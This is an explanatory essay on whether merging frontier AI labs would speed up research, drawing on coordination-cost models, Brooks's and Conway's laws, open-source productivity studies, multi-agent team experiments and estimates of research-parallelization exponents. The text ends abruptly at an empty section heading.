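# Would merging frontier AI labs speed up research? Team size, coordination costs and the concentration of top researchers

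## What merging labs would change, and how research output is measured

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They compete for the same researchers and work on many of the same problems, mostly without sharing their findings. A merger would put the research staff of several labs, and perhaps their computing power, under one management. Whether AI research would then go faster depends partly on how research organisations work in general, which economists and sociologists have studied for decades, and partly on conditions in AI companies, where researchers often need a great deal of computing power just to test an idea. The question also comes up in the published debate on whether governments should combine the labs into a single project.

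Suppose three equally good labs, each with 1,000 researchers and the same supply of chips, merge into a single lab of 3,000. If nobody joins or leaves and nobody buys new chips, any change in the pace of research has to come from how the people and the machines work together.

### What a merger pools and what it ends

Researchers already move between labs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from the data company Zeki Data showing that 25% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. But they move one at a time, sometimes after a long delay. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind holds some researchers to noncompete clauses lasting six to twelve months. In a merged lab, someone who knows how to rescue a failing training run could start work on it the same day.

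A merger would also let the labs share methods they now keep to themselves. Nolan, citing earlier Financial Times reporting, writes that DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers to stop competitors from benefiting. A rival that needs one of those results must wait for it, hire someone who knows it or rediscover it. Economists call it "stepping on toes" when several labs duplicate work by finding the same thing separately. The more knowledge already leaks between labs, the less duplication a merger would prevent. Papers, departing staff, released models and imitation all carry knowledge from one lab to another, which is usually called spillover, and a lab that loses people to three rivals every year probably doesn't keep its secrets for long.

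A merger would also pool the labs' computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, converted OpenAI's disclosed data-centre capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit. It put Anthropic at probably more than 1 million at the end of 2025. It could not give a clear figure for Google DeepMind or Meta, because their parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and other uses. The total number of chips would stay the same after a merger, but one management could run an experiment too large for any of the separate labs, or move chips from a weak project at one former lab to a strong one at another.

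One drawback of a merger is that the labs would no longer decide separately what to try. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen described how he and a colleague rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one to two months and allocate computing power accordingly. He said the hardest decisions are about the projects OpenAI cannot fund. With three labs making their own rankings, an idea ranked low at one may rank high at another, but a merged lab would have only one ranking of perhaps 900 projects.

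Chen's example of a good decision shows why this could matter. More than two years before the interview, OpenAI bet on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Chen said the bet was unpopular because the existing training methods were working well. He has an obvious interest in telling the story this way. Still, merging three labs would leave an unpopular idea with one management that could back it instead of three.

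The effect of losing rivalry is harder to judge. Chen complained in the same interview about the temptation to ship a small update that puts a lab ahead for a few weeks. Some DeepMind researchers told Nolan that as Google tried to catch up with its competitors, work on its Gemini models displaced the open-ended science that had drawn them there. A merged lab with no close competitor could be more patient, but it would also be under less pressure to work quickly.

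### Faster than what?

The claim that a merged lab would be faster can mean faster than the best single lab, faster than all the separate labs together, or faster per researcher. People often switch between these meanings, and the claim may be true under some but not others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three separate labs each make 100 useful improvements to their methods in a year, and that the merged lab makes 170. If all three separate labs independently make the same 20 improvements, and the other 80 at each lab are unique to it, the field produces 20 + 3 × 80 = 260 different improvements. If they have 80 improvements in common and only 20 are unique to each lab, the field produces 80 + 3 × 20 = 140.

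| Yearly improvements | Separate labs, 20 in common | Separate labs, 80 in common | Merged lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the best single lab | 100 | 100 | 170 |
| Across the field, each counted once | 260 | 140 | 170 |
| Per 100 researchers, repeats included | 10 | 10 | 5.7 |

With little duplication, the merged lab outperforms the best single lab but does worse than the field as a whole and worse per researcher. With heavy duplication, it also outperforms the field, but it still looks worse per researcher because that measure counts a duplicated improvement once for each lab that made it. In this example, the merged lab matches the field when 65 of each lab's 100 improvements are common to all the labs.

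The merged lab would outperform the best single lab as long as the extra 2,000 people added anything at all. A government that wants one national champion ahead of a foreign rival may care only about that comparison. But judging whether AI research as a whole would speed up requires the comparison with the field. The per-researcher figure mainly matters to whoever pays the salaries.

The 260 improvements are split among three companies, however, and no single model contains them all. Without any spillover between labs, the best model would contain only 100 of them. To match what the merged lab knows, a separate lab would have to pick up 70 of the 160 improvements that only its rivals had found, or about 44%. Merging therefore looks better when labs are more secretive.

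### What counts as research output

Effective research output is the rate at which an organisation improves its AI methods. Improvements vary in size, and the quantities that are easiest to count track this rate poorly.

The number of papers falls when a lab imposes an embargo, even if its researchers discover just as much as before. The amount of code is also an unreliable measure of research progress. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that the company's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says of the company's own statistics that code is easy to count but its relationship to research progress is uncertain, so the Anthropic figure shouldn't be read as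 45 times the research progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its available computing power had also grown a lot.

A better measure is efficiency, meaning how little computing power a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training technique gets the same result from half the chips, efficiency has doubled, regardless of who wrote the code or how many papers came out of it. The cleanest data come from outside the frontier labs. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers estimate the gain in playing strength each time they add an innovation. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same strength, and measured research effort by the number of tests that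 developers ran on proposed changes. Nobody outside the frontier labs has a similar record of the labs' research.

### The law of motion

To get from researchers to progress, growth economists use a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, and that Epoch AI applies to software:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of a lab's methods. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and dividing it by A gives a proportional growth rate, such as 40% a year. E is research effort, measured in people, money or experiments.

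The parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), describes how the growth rate responds when more effort is applied at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ = 1 and has no effect if λ = 0. The exponent β (beta) describes how research gets harder or easier as technology advances. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), so a positive β means that the easy ideas are found first. The constant θ (theta) sets the scale and covers everything the other symbols leave out, including how well the organisation is run.

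Suppose a lab's efficiency grows by 40% a year and λ is 0.5, a value that keeps the arithmetic easy but that the evidence does not settle on. Doubling the number of researchers, with everything else fixed, multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, raising it to roughly 57% a year. Reaching 80% would take four times the original staff. Tripling the staff, as in the merger, multiplies the growth rate by 3^0.5, or about 1.73, close to the ratio of 170 to 100 in the table.

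That boost fades if β is positive, because the merged lab uses up the easier ideas sooner and its growth rate falls back towards that of a lab of 1,000. The merged lab still keeps a lead in the level of technology. With constant effort, the equation implies that the ratio between its efficiency and that of a single lab left alone approaches 3^(λ/β). Epoch AI estimated λ/β for Stockfish at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If AI research resembled chess programming in this respect (a big if), the merged lab would end up about 2.5 times as efficient as the lone lab, or between 2.1 and 2.9 times within one standard error.

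This again compares the merged organisation with a single lab. For the field, the result depends on the value used for E. If the three labs share all their findings, they already act as one research effort of 3,000 people, and the formula gives the same growth before and after the merger. If they share nothing, each advances on the work of 1,000 people, and merging multiplies the pace by 3^λ. Real labs are somewhere in between, so at λ = 0.5 the merger would initially raise the leading lab's pace by between zero and 73%, provided that the merged organisation is as well run as the three it replaced.

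That proviso raises a serious difficulty, because λ can fall below 1 for more than one reason and a single estimate can't distinguish between them. Researchers may duplicate each other's work, or they may lose time to coordination, which covers informing, waiting for, managing and integrating the work of others. Three separate labs already duplicate work, probably more than one lab would, but they spend almost no time coordinating with each other. If λ is low because of duplication, a merger risks little and may recover some of the wasted effort, but if λ is low because of coordination, a merger creates a loss that the separate labs never had.

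The formula has other gaps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that standard growth models let research run in parallel without limit, so that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. He thinks this is wrong because work is hard to divide and put back together. When effort means only human or machine thinking, the formula also leaves out the computing power used for experiments. The three-lab merger triples that computing power as well, whereas hiring alone does not increase it.

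### How many researchers the labs have

Nobody publishes comparable counts of researchers at each frontier lab. Nolan reports the broadest recent figure, from Zeki Data, which counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026, an average of about 2,100 per company. Zeki included research scientists, machine-learning engineers and members of technical staff, but not managers or executives. It used public information and may have missed people.

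A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. In the Core Memory interview of December 2025, Chen and his interviewer put the core of OpenAI's research organisation at about 500 people, in a company of thousands. The fourfold difference seems to come mostly from who counts as a researcher, though the average also combines companies of very different sizes. A reasonable round number between the two is 1,000 people per lab.

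Total staff numbers are firmer but less useful, since they include sales, support and other staff. Tetley's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's registration statement gives 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. Yet Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart last updated in May 2026, gave around 3,000. Either the company grew by more than three quarters in about four months or the earlier number was already out of date. Epoch AI warns that a staff count reported on one day may be months old.

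Zeki found that research and engineering headcount had grown by roughly 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, against 27% at DeepMind. Even without a merger, OpenAI would triple its technical staff in a little over a year and a half at that rate, and Anthropic in about fourteen months.

Headcount also captures less and less of E. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labour for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. An agent's workday is worth less than a researcher's, since over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Even so, a lab with 1,000 employees may now have the research input of a considerably larger one.

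This uncertainty about headcount matters little for the law of motion, which depends only on the ratio of the merged lab's effort to each original lab's effort. When three equal labs merge, that ratio is three whether each began with 500 people or 2,000. Headcount matters more for coordination, because 6,000 people are harder to keep informed than 1,500.

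## How coordination costs grow with the number of people

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframes. When the project fell behind schedule he added programmers, and he later concluded that they had delayed it further. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) states what software engineers now call Brooks's law: adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", but the reasons behind it also apply to research.

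### Brooks's law

Some tasks take the same time however many people work on them. Brooks compared them to pregnancy, which lasts nine months regardless of the number of women. He thought many software tasks were like this because debugging has to be done in sequence. Such tasks limit how much any lab gains from working in parallel.

Even when people can divide a task, newcomers have to learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work from the people already doing the work. Suppose five people join a project that has ten. For the first month, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of one colleague's time, so the team does 7.5 person-months of work instead of 10. After that, all 15 work at full speed. If the original ten needed one more month to finish, the project now finishes about five days late. If they needed three more months, it finishes two weeks early.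 Adding the five people saves time only if the original team needed more than a month and a half to finish.

Brooks's law therefore matters mostly when deadlines are short. Researchers in a merged lab would already know the field, but each would be unfamiliar with two-thirds of the organisation and much of its code. AI research has no completion date, so the merged lab would have time to make up for the time they spent learning these. The lost time would matter more if a government merged labs to win a race lasting a few months.

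Training also continues after the first year. Brooks cited an estimate that a long project should expect to replace 20% of its staff annually. At that rate, a merged lab of 3,000 would train 600 replacements a year, the same total as three separate labs of 1,000. Turnover therefore counts against the merger only if new staff take longer to learn how a larger organisation works.

Communication grows faster than headcount. If every part of a job has to be coordinated separately with every other part, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each person can pair with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Doubling a team from three people to six therefore raises the number of pairs from 3 to 15.

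A lab of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs of people, so three such labs contain about 1.5 million. Merging them into one lab of 3,000 adds 3 million pairs, for a total of about 4.5 million. Each new pair consists of people from two different former labs.

### A model in which every colleague takes some time

The number of pairs only matters if pairs use up working time. Suppose each colleague takes 1% of a person's week, in meetings, messages and waiting. In a team of n, each person keeps 1 − 0.01(n − 1) of the week for their own work, and the team's output, measured in full-time workers, is:

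n(1 − 0.01(n − 1))

| Team size | Time left for each person's own work | Team output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 25 | 76% | 19.0 |
| 50 | 51% | 25.5 |
| 75 | 26% | 19.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 |

Output peaks at about 50 people. Someone who joins a team of n people has 1 − 0.01n of a week left for work, but also takes a total of 0.01n of a week from the existing members. The net gain is therefore 1 − 0.02n of a week, which is zero when n is 50. Past that size, each new person reduces the team's output, even though they work hard.

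The team size that maximizes output depends on how much time coordination is assumed to take. If coordinating with each colleague takes a share c of a person's week, output is highest at roughly 1/(2c) people. A lab of 3,000 people would be at that maximum if each colleague took about 24 seconds of a 40-hour week.

If the share is 0.01%, or about 14 seconds a week, a lab of 1,000 loses 10% of its time to coordination and produces the work of 900 people. Three such labs produce the work of 2,700 people. The merged lab loses 30% of its time and produces the work of 2,100, which is 2.3 times as much as one lab but 22% less than the three together. To match them, it would have to prevent duplicated work equal to 22% of what the separate labs produce.

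### Why organisations of thousands still function

No one in an organisation of 3,000 people deals with all the others. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the programmer Melvin Conway counted the possible communication paths and concluded that even a moderately small organisation has to restrict them to get any work done. The usual restriction is a chain of command, in which each person has one superior and at most about seven subordinates.

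A chain of command for 3,000 people needs only 2,999 reporting lines. If each manager has seven subordinates, five levels can hold 2,801 people, more than enough for a lab of 1,000. Merging three such labs under one head adds a sixth level. The share of people who are managers stays at about one in seven, and the longest route between two researchers grows from eight steps to ten. On this arithmetic, the merger adds very little coordination work, so the number of pairs alone is a weak argument against it.

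However, a hierarchy saves time by preventing conversations, some of which would have been useful. Researchers will often not bother to propose an idea that has to pass through ten people, and each manager may leave out an important detail. Leaders also have limited time. If Mark Chen and his colleague at OpenAI spent ten minutes on each of the 300 or so projects they rank, they would need 50 hours, and a merged lab's 900 projects would take 150. They would have to spend less time on each project or delegate, and if they delegated, nobody would compare all the projects.

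Conway also thought that every time a manager narrows somebody's task, the organisation loses the ability to produce some designs, because the people who would have to work them out together no longer talk. Organisations therefore tend to produce systems that copy their own communication structure, a claim now called Conway's law. His article, reprinted in full in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, gives the example of a contractor with eight people who had to write two compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions). Five people wrote one compiler, which ran in five phases, and three wrote the other, which ran in three.

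That is an anecdote, but the same page cites Harvard Business School research that found distributed teams tend to develop more modular products. If the pattern holds in AI, a merged lab that kept its three former labs as divisions would probably end up with three sets of methods. Most of the 3 million new pairs of people would not need to coordinate, but the lab would lose much of the benefit of pooling knowledge, because some of those pairs have to talk to share a training method across the old boundaries.

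Conway also explained why large organisations put too many people on a design. A manager who misses a deadline without using everyone available looks incompetent, so managers divide up work that two people might have done better. A manager with 3,000 researchers would feel more pressure to do this than one with 1,000.

Another way to reduce communication is to divide the work into modules, parts that different groups can build without knowing much about each other's work. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed that how much communication this saves depends on where the boundaries between modules lie. His example was a small program that takes lines of text and lists, in alphabetical order, every version of each line that can be made by moving words from the front to the back.

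Parnas divided the program in two ways. The conventional way made each processing step (reading the text, shifting the words, sorting and printing) a module. All the modules relied on the same format for storing text, so the groups writing them would have had to agree on it, and changing it later would have meant changing every module. In the other version, a single module stored the text and hid its method from the rest. The groups would have had to agree only on a few simple commands, such as one that returns a given character of a given word, and changing the storage format would have affected only one module.

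Parnas called this principle information hiding. The groups must still agree on the connections between modules before they start, and a program built this way with ordinary methods runs less efficiently because it keeps switching between modules. Parnas also noted that the systems people most often cited as problem cases were already highly modular, so dividing up the work was not enough.

The approach works best when people can predict which decisions will change, which is easier for a text index than for research. A new mix of training data may alter whether a change to a model's architecture helps, in which case the groups responsible for data and architecture have to talk. Conway argued that who needs to talk to whom depends on the current design, and that the first design is almost never the best. An organisation that fixes the boundaries between its groups early reduces communication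 but may make a better idea harder to pursue.

Shared tools help reduce coordination costs because they let people use each other's work without having to talk first. A researcher can look up a colleague's failed experiment in a common log, and automatic tests can catch a change that breaks someone else's code. But somebody has to maintain the tools, and three merged labs would start with three sets of them.

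### What larger teams gain

All these costs would make the best team a single person if working together brought no benefit. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, weighed coordination against the gain from specialisation. A doctor who specialises in surgery gets better at it than one who operates occasionally, and also has more reason to study it. In their model, the net output of each team member is:

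y = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is the benefit of specialisation, which grows with team size, n, and with general knowledge, H. C is the coordination cost per member, which also grows with n. It includes misunderstandings, shirking by people who receive only a small share of the result, and demands for extra reward from people whose task the others can't do without. The team is at its best size when one more member would add as much to C as to B. Without C, the best team would include everyone in the market.

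As an invented example, suppose B is n^0.3 and C is 0.01n. Net output per member then peaks at a team size of about 129. Total output keeps rising until the team has about 389 members, because each person added between those sizes lowers the average but still increases the total. If greater knowledge doubles B at every team size, the size with the highest net output per member rises to about 347.

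Becker and Murphy used this last effect to explain why work becomes more specialised as knowledge grows. Probably no more than 15% of American physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% by the late twentieth. If AI research is also becoming more specialised, the best size for a team may well be larger now than when a few people could understand an entire training system.

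A larger team doesn't have to be a larger company. Becker and Murphy counted the separate firms that supply car doors to General Motors as part of the team that builds its cars, coordinated through contracts. Whether a company should absorb its suppliers depends on whether managers or markets can coordinate the work at lower cost. Frontier labs mostly keep their findings secret instead of selling them to each other, so the market does little to coordinate their work. That strengthens the case for a merger, but also the case for licensing methods, which would create far fewer new pairs of people who need to coordinate.

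### Measurements from open-source software

Becker and Murphy's model does not specify the best team size, so it has to be measured. Open-source software projects are convenient to study because they keep a public record of who changed the code and when. Researchers who used those records have reached opposite conclusions.

The Ringelmann effect, named after the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, is the tendency of people to become less productive as their group grows. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found strong evidence of it in 58 major open-source projects, which had more than 30,000 developers and 500,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) in total.

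*Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) recounts that they also looked for a cause of the fall in productivity. Two developers are linked when one edits code that the other wrote, and the density of these links is a rough measure of how much coordination the project requires. If density stays the same while a team doubles, each developer has to deal with about twice as many colleagues, much as in the model above. The results suggested that growing coordination overhead was one reason productivity fell.

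Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, reported that output in open-source projects grows faster than the number of developers. Their subtitle, "1 + 1 = 2.5", means that twice as many developers produce two and a half times as much, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 1.32. They argued that the benefits of working together are easier to see in open source because developers communicate through cheap electronic tools, so interacting takes little effort.

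Part of the conflict comes from how researchers define a team, since open-source projects, unlike companies, have no staff list. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), which defends the superlinear result in reply to Scholtes and his co-authors, describes a core group that may write up to 90% of the code, surrounded by occasional contributors, one-time contributors and people who only follow the discussion.

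Suppose ten core developers make 90 commits each and ten occasional contributors make 10 each, an average of 50. If 90 newcomers then make one commit each, the average falls below 10, even though nobody is working more slowly. A researcher will therefore find a severe Ringelmann effect if they count everyone, but no change if they count only the core developers.

Measurement can also make larger teams look more productive than they are. If a researcher counts only the people who contributed in a given week, the week before a release will have more active developers, each doing more than usual. Output then appears to grow faster than the team, but the deadline caused both increases. Popular projects that are already doing well also attract more developers. Finally, counting commits gives a different result from counting lines of code if larger teams ask for smaller, more frequent changes.

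Project size also matters. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), which examines biases in this kind of measurement, cites a study of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors that again found superlinear growth. It also cites work in which productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally. Both findings could hold even if large projects show a Ringelmann effect, since small teams may benefit from extra members that large teams can't use.

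These results imply very different outcomes for a merger. With an exponent of 1.32, tripling a lab's staff would multiply its output by about 4.3, which is 42% more than three separate labs produce. With any exponent below 1, the merged lab would produce less than the three. But neither side measured anything close to a merger. Open-source contributors choose their own tasks and can leave at any time, and commits are a poor measure of research. The superlinear result especially seems to depend too much on who happened to be active to support a forecast for 3,000 employees.

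### Experiments with teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and responding to the results. Experimenters can vary the number of agents working on a task while keeping the model, instructions and computing budget the same, which nobody can do with human researchers. These experiments also matter to the labs because OpenAI's research organisation already uses more agent labour than human labour.

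*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released by 2025. It compared a single agent with small teams organised in four ways. In the first, the agents worked separately and a final step pasted their answers together. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and in the fourth, they had a coordinator but could also message each other directly. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member had less.

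| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Change with a coordinator | Change with separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

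Across all the tasks and team structures, the average change relative to the single agent was −0.3%, but the differences between them were very large. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news about a company while another read its regulatory filings and a third studied its operations, and a coordinator could combine what they found. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough.

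The result was the opposite in Minecraft planning. To make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed. The others used up the budget on messages.

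Because the total budget was fixed, the two team columns loosely resemble the choice between a merged lab and separate labs with the same resources. The coordinated team did better on five of the six sets of tasks. But the comparison is unfair to separate labs, because the experiment pasted the separate agents' answers together without choosing between them. Customers can choose the best of several labs' models, and labs can copy each other's successes.

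Some of the numbers are also uncertain. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination, with a typical margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues reported that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The table fits this fairly well, but the statistical term for the effect, which combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, did not pass their own stricter checks, so they treat it as a pattern rather than a confirmed result.

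The experiment also gives a rough agent version of Brooks's pair count. A single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, to complete a task. Teams with a coordinator needed 27.7, and those that combined a coordinator with direct messages needed 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so an exponent of 1.724 means that turns grow slightly more slowly than pairs. The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. But it averages over very different teams. With three agents, those working separately needed 11.4 turns, while those that debated needed 26.1. Structure mattered about as much as size, and results from teams this small don't justify applying the exponent to thousands of agents or people.

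Kim and colleagues concluded that a fixed budget is spread too thin beyond three or four agents, but that limit looks less firm in their own test of teams of up to nine. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer when its agents debated as equals, and when they had a coordinator, it gained less from each agent added beyond five.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of up to 32 AI agents. The teams built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, with the same model, instructions and range of roles at every team size. The study measured tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. As teams grew, tokens per agent fell at first and then rose, with the minimum at around eight agents for seven of the applications and six for the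 other.

The fall in average token use per agent up to a team size of eight is not very informative, since a fixed job leaves less for each agent to do as the team grows. The rise beyond eight is more informative because it means that total token use grew faster than the number of agents, even though the job was the same size. Extra messages and repeated work would both have that effect. But token counts don't measure the quality or speed of the work, so the team size that used the fewest tokens per agent is not necessarily the most productive one.

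Wu and colleagues then tried the surgical team, a remedy Brooks had proposed for human programmers. In a surgical team, a few specialists work through a central figure instead of all talking to each other. Wu and colleagues' version used a coordinating agent and let specialists message each other directly only where one part of the work depended on another. Its quality and token use were fairly close to those of existing agent systems, but it took longer to finish.

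## How much progress rises when more researchers work in parallel

Coordination is only one reason why doubling a research staff may not double the rate of progress. The parallelization exponent, λ, expresses the combined effect of all the reasons as one number. Doubling the staff makes progress 1.32 times as fast if λ is 0.4, 1.41 times if it is 0.5 and 1.62 times if it is 0.7. Researchers use a much wider range of values than this, partly because the data are poor and partly because people mean different things by λ.

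### What λ combines

Duplication lowers λ even if everybody works as hard as before. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas, and each team picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. Fifty teams will try about 40 different ideas, and 100 teams will try about 63. Doubling the number of teams multiplies the number of ideas tried by 1.6, so λ is about 0.68.

Coordination costs and a fall in the quality of new recruits also lower λ. A lab that grows quickly usually hires the best available people first, so the average quality of its researchers falls. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that the number of people improving language models had roughly tripled each year, but had only doubled after adjusting for quality. If λ is 0.7 for researchers of equal quality, that doubling raises the rate of progress by a factor of 1.62.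 Calculating λ from the tripled headcount instead would give only 0.44. A merger of equally good labs avoids this loss because it doesn't recruit anyone.

Serial depth is the number of research steps that must be done one after another. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training runs can now take three months or more. If a new method needs four such runs, each based on the results of the last, developing it takes at least a year, however many people work on it.

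Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much this matters. If a share s of the original working time has to be spent in sequence, having n times as many workers speeds up the whole job by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on problems that computers can't solve in parallel, calls this a hard upper bound on the gain from parallel work. The table applies the formula to an imaginary lab where 20% of the work is sequential and the rest divides perfectly.

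| Researchers | Speed compared with 1,000 | λ for the latest tripling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | |
| 3,000 | 2.14 | 0.69 |
| 9,000 | 3.46 | 0.44 |
| 27,000 | 4.35 | 0.21 |

The lab can never work more than five times as fast. The last column also shows that when some of the work is sequential, λ falls as the lab grows, so a value measured on small teams will be too high for large ones.

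Some estimates of λ include the effect of scarce computing power. If a lab doubles its staff but buys no chips, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) account for this with a separate exponent, α, which describes how much progress depends on people's thinking rather than on experiments. Their median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α. With a fixed supply of chips, the exponents multiply to 0.3, so doubling the staff speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.23. Someone who ignored computing power would report that 0.3 as λ. A merger pools chips as well as people, so a λ that includes a shortage of chips understates how much the merger would speed up research.

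### Why a field and a single lab can differ

In the example with 100 ideas, a manager who knew all of them could give each team a different one. Going from 50 teams to 100 would then double the number of ideas tried, and λ would be 1 instead of 0.68. Beyond 100 teams, λ would drop to zero because the extra teams would have nothing new to try. Real managers have no complete list of good ideas, and they sometimes want two teams on an important problem. Still, dividing up the work can change λ even when the people and the ideas stay the same.

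Most estimates of λ use data on whole fields. A critic of an earlier model of Davidson's argued that AI research should have a low λ because competing companies chase the same innovations, the United States and China duplicate each other's work, and inexperienced investors fund hopeless projects. These are good reasons to expect a low λ across the field, but none of them applies when one lab hires more people. Merging the companies would prevent much of the duplication between them, which is one of the main reasons to merge. Applying a field-wide λ to the merged lab's staff would still count that duplication as a loss.

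The error can also go the other way, because field-wide data may miss most of the coordination cost of a single large organisation.

### What the data can and can't show

Even for a whole field, historical trends reveal little about λ itself, because they mix it with β, the exponent for how quickly research gets harder. If efficiency, A, and research effort, E, both grow at steady rates, the term A^(−β) · E^λ in the law of motion has to stay constant, which requires:

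λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort

If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, the ratio of λ to β is 2. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25 both fit this history perfectly. But tripling the researchers would initially triple the growth rate under the first pair and raise it by 73% under the second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a value for λ and calculates the other exponent from the ratio because, according to its documentation, the most reliable estimates usually apply to the ratio.

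*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated the exponents for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates and got 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. But halving both exponents, which makes λ 0.70, would fit steady growth equally well, so these estimates aren't good evidence that research has increasing returns to scale.

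The ratio is also uncertain. Its central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three areas, and the widest 90% interval ran from 0.38 to 2.7. Counting papers misses a lot of relevant work. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a component of modern language models that owes much to computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves out that research, but a count of all vision papers would include many unrelated to language models. To measure output, they had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume a constant rate of progress.

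They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. They put the continuous growth rates at 1.1 a year for efficiency, 1.3 for computing expenditure and 0.85 for staff. A rate of 1.1 means roughly tripling every year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, which produces a ratio of about 0.96. This comes closer to measuring a frontier lab, but it ignores everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers, and it still doesn't separate λ from β.

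Estimates from other kinds of software have similar problems. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) covers the Stockfish chess data and four other areas. Its 90% intervals for those four are wide: 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.28 to 6.90 for programs that solve logic problems, and 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, a method of optimisation. Even the chess data are only weak evidence that more effort caused faster progress, since developers may have run more tests because the project was already going well.

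The best-known study of research productivity, by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists in 2020, doesn't provide a λ for a merger either. Chan and colleagues cite its finding that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed far more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate, but this finding mainly concerns how quickly ideas get harder to find. The study also measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people.

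### The values in use

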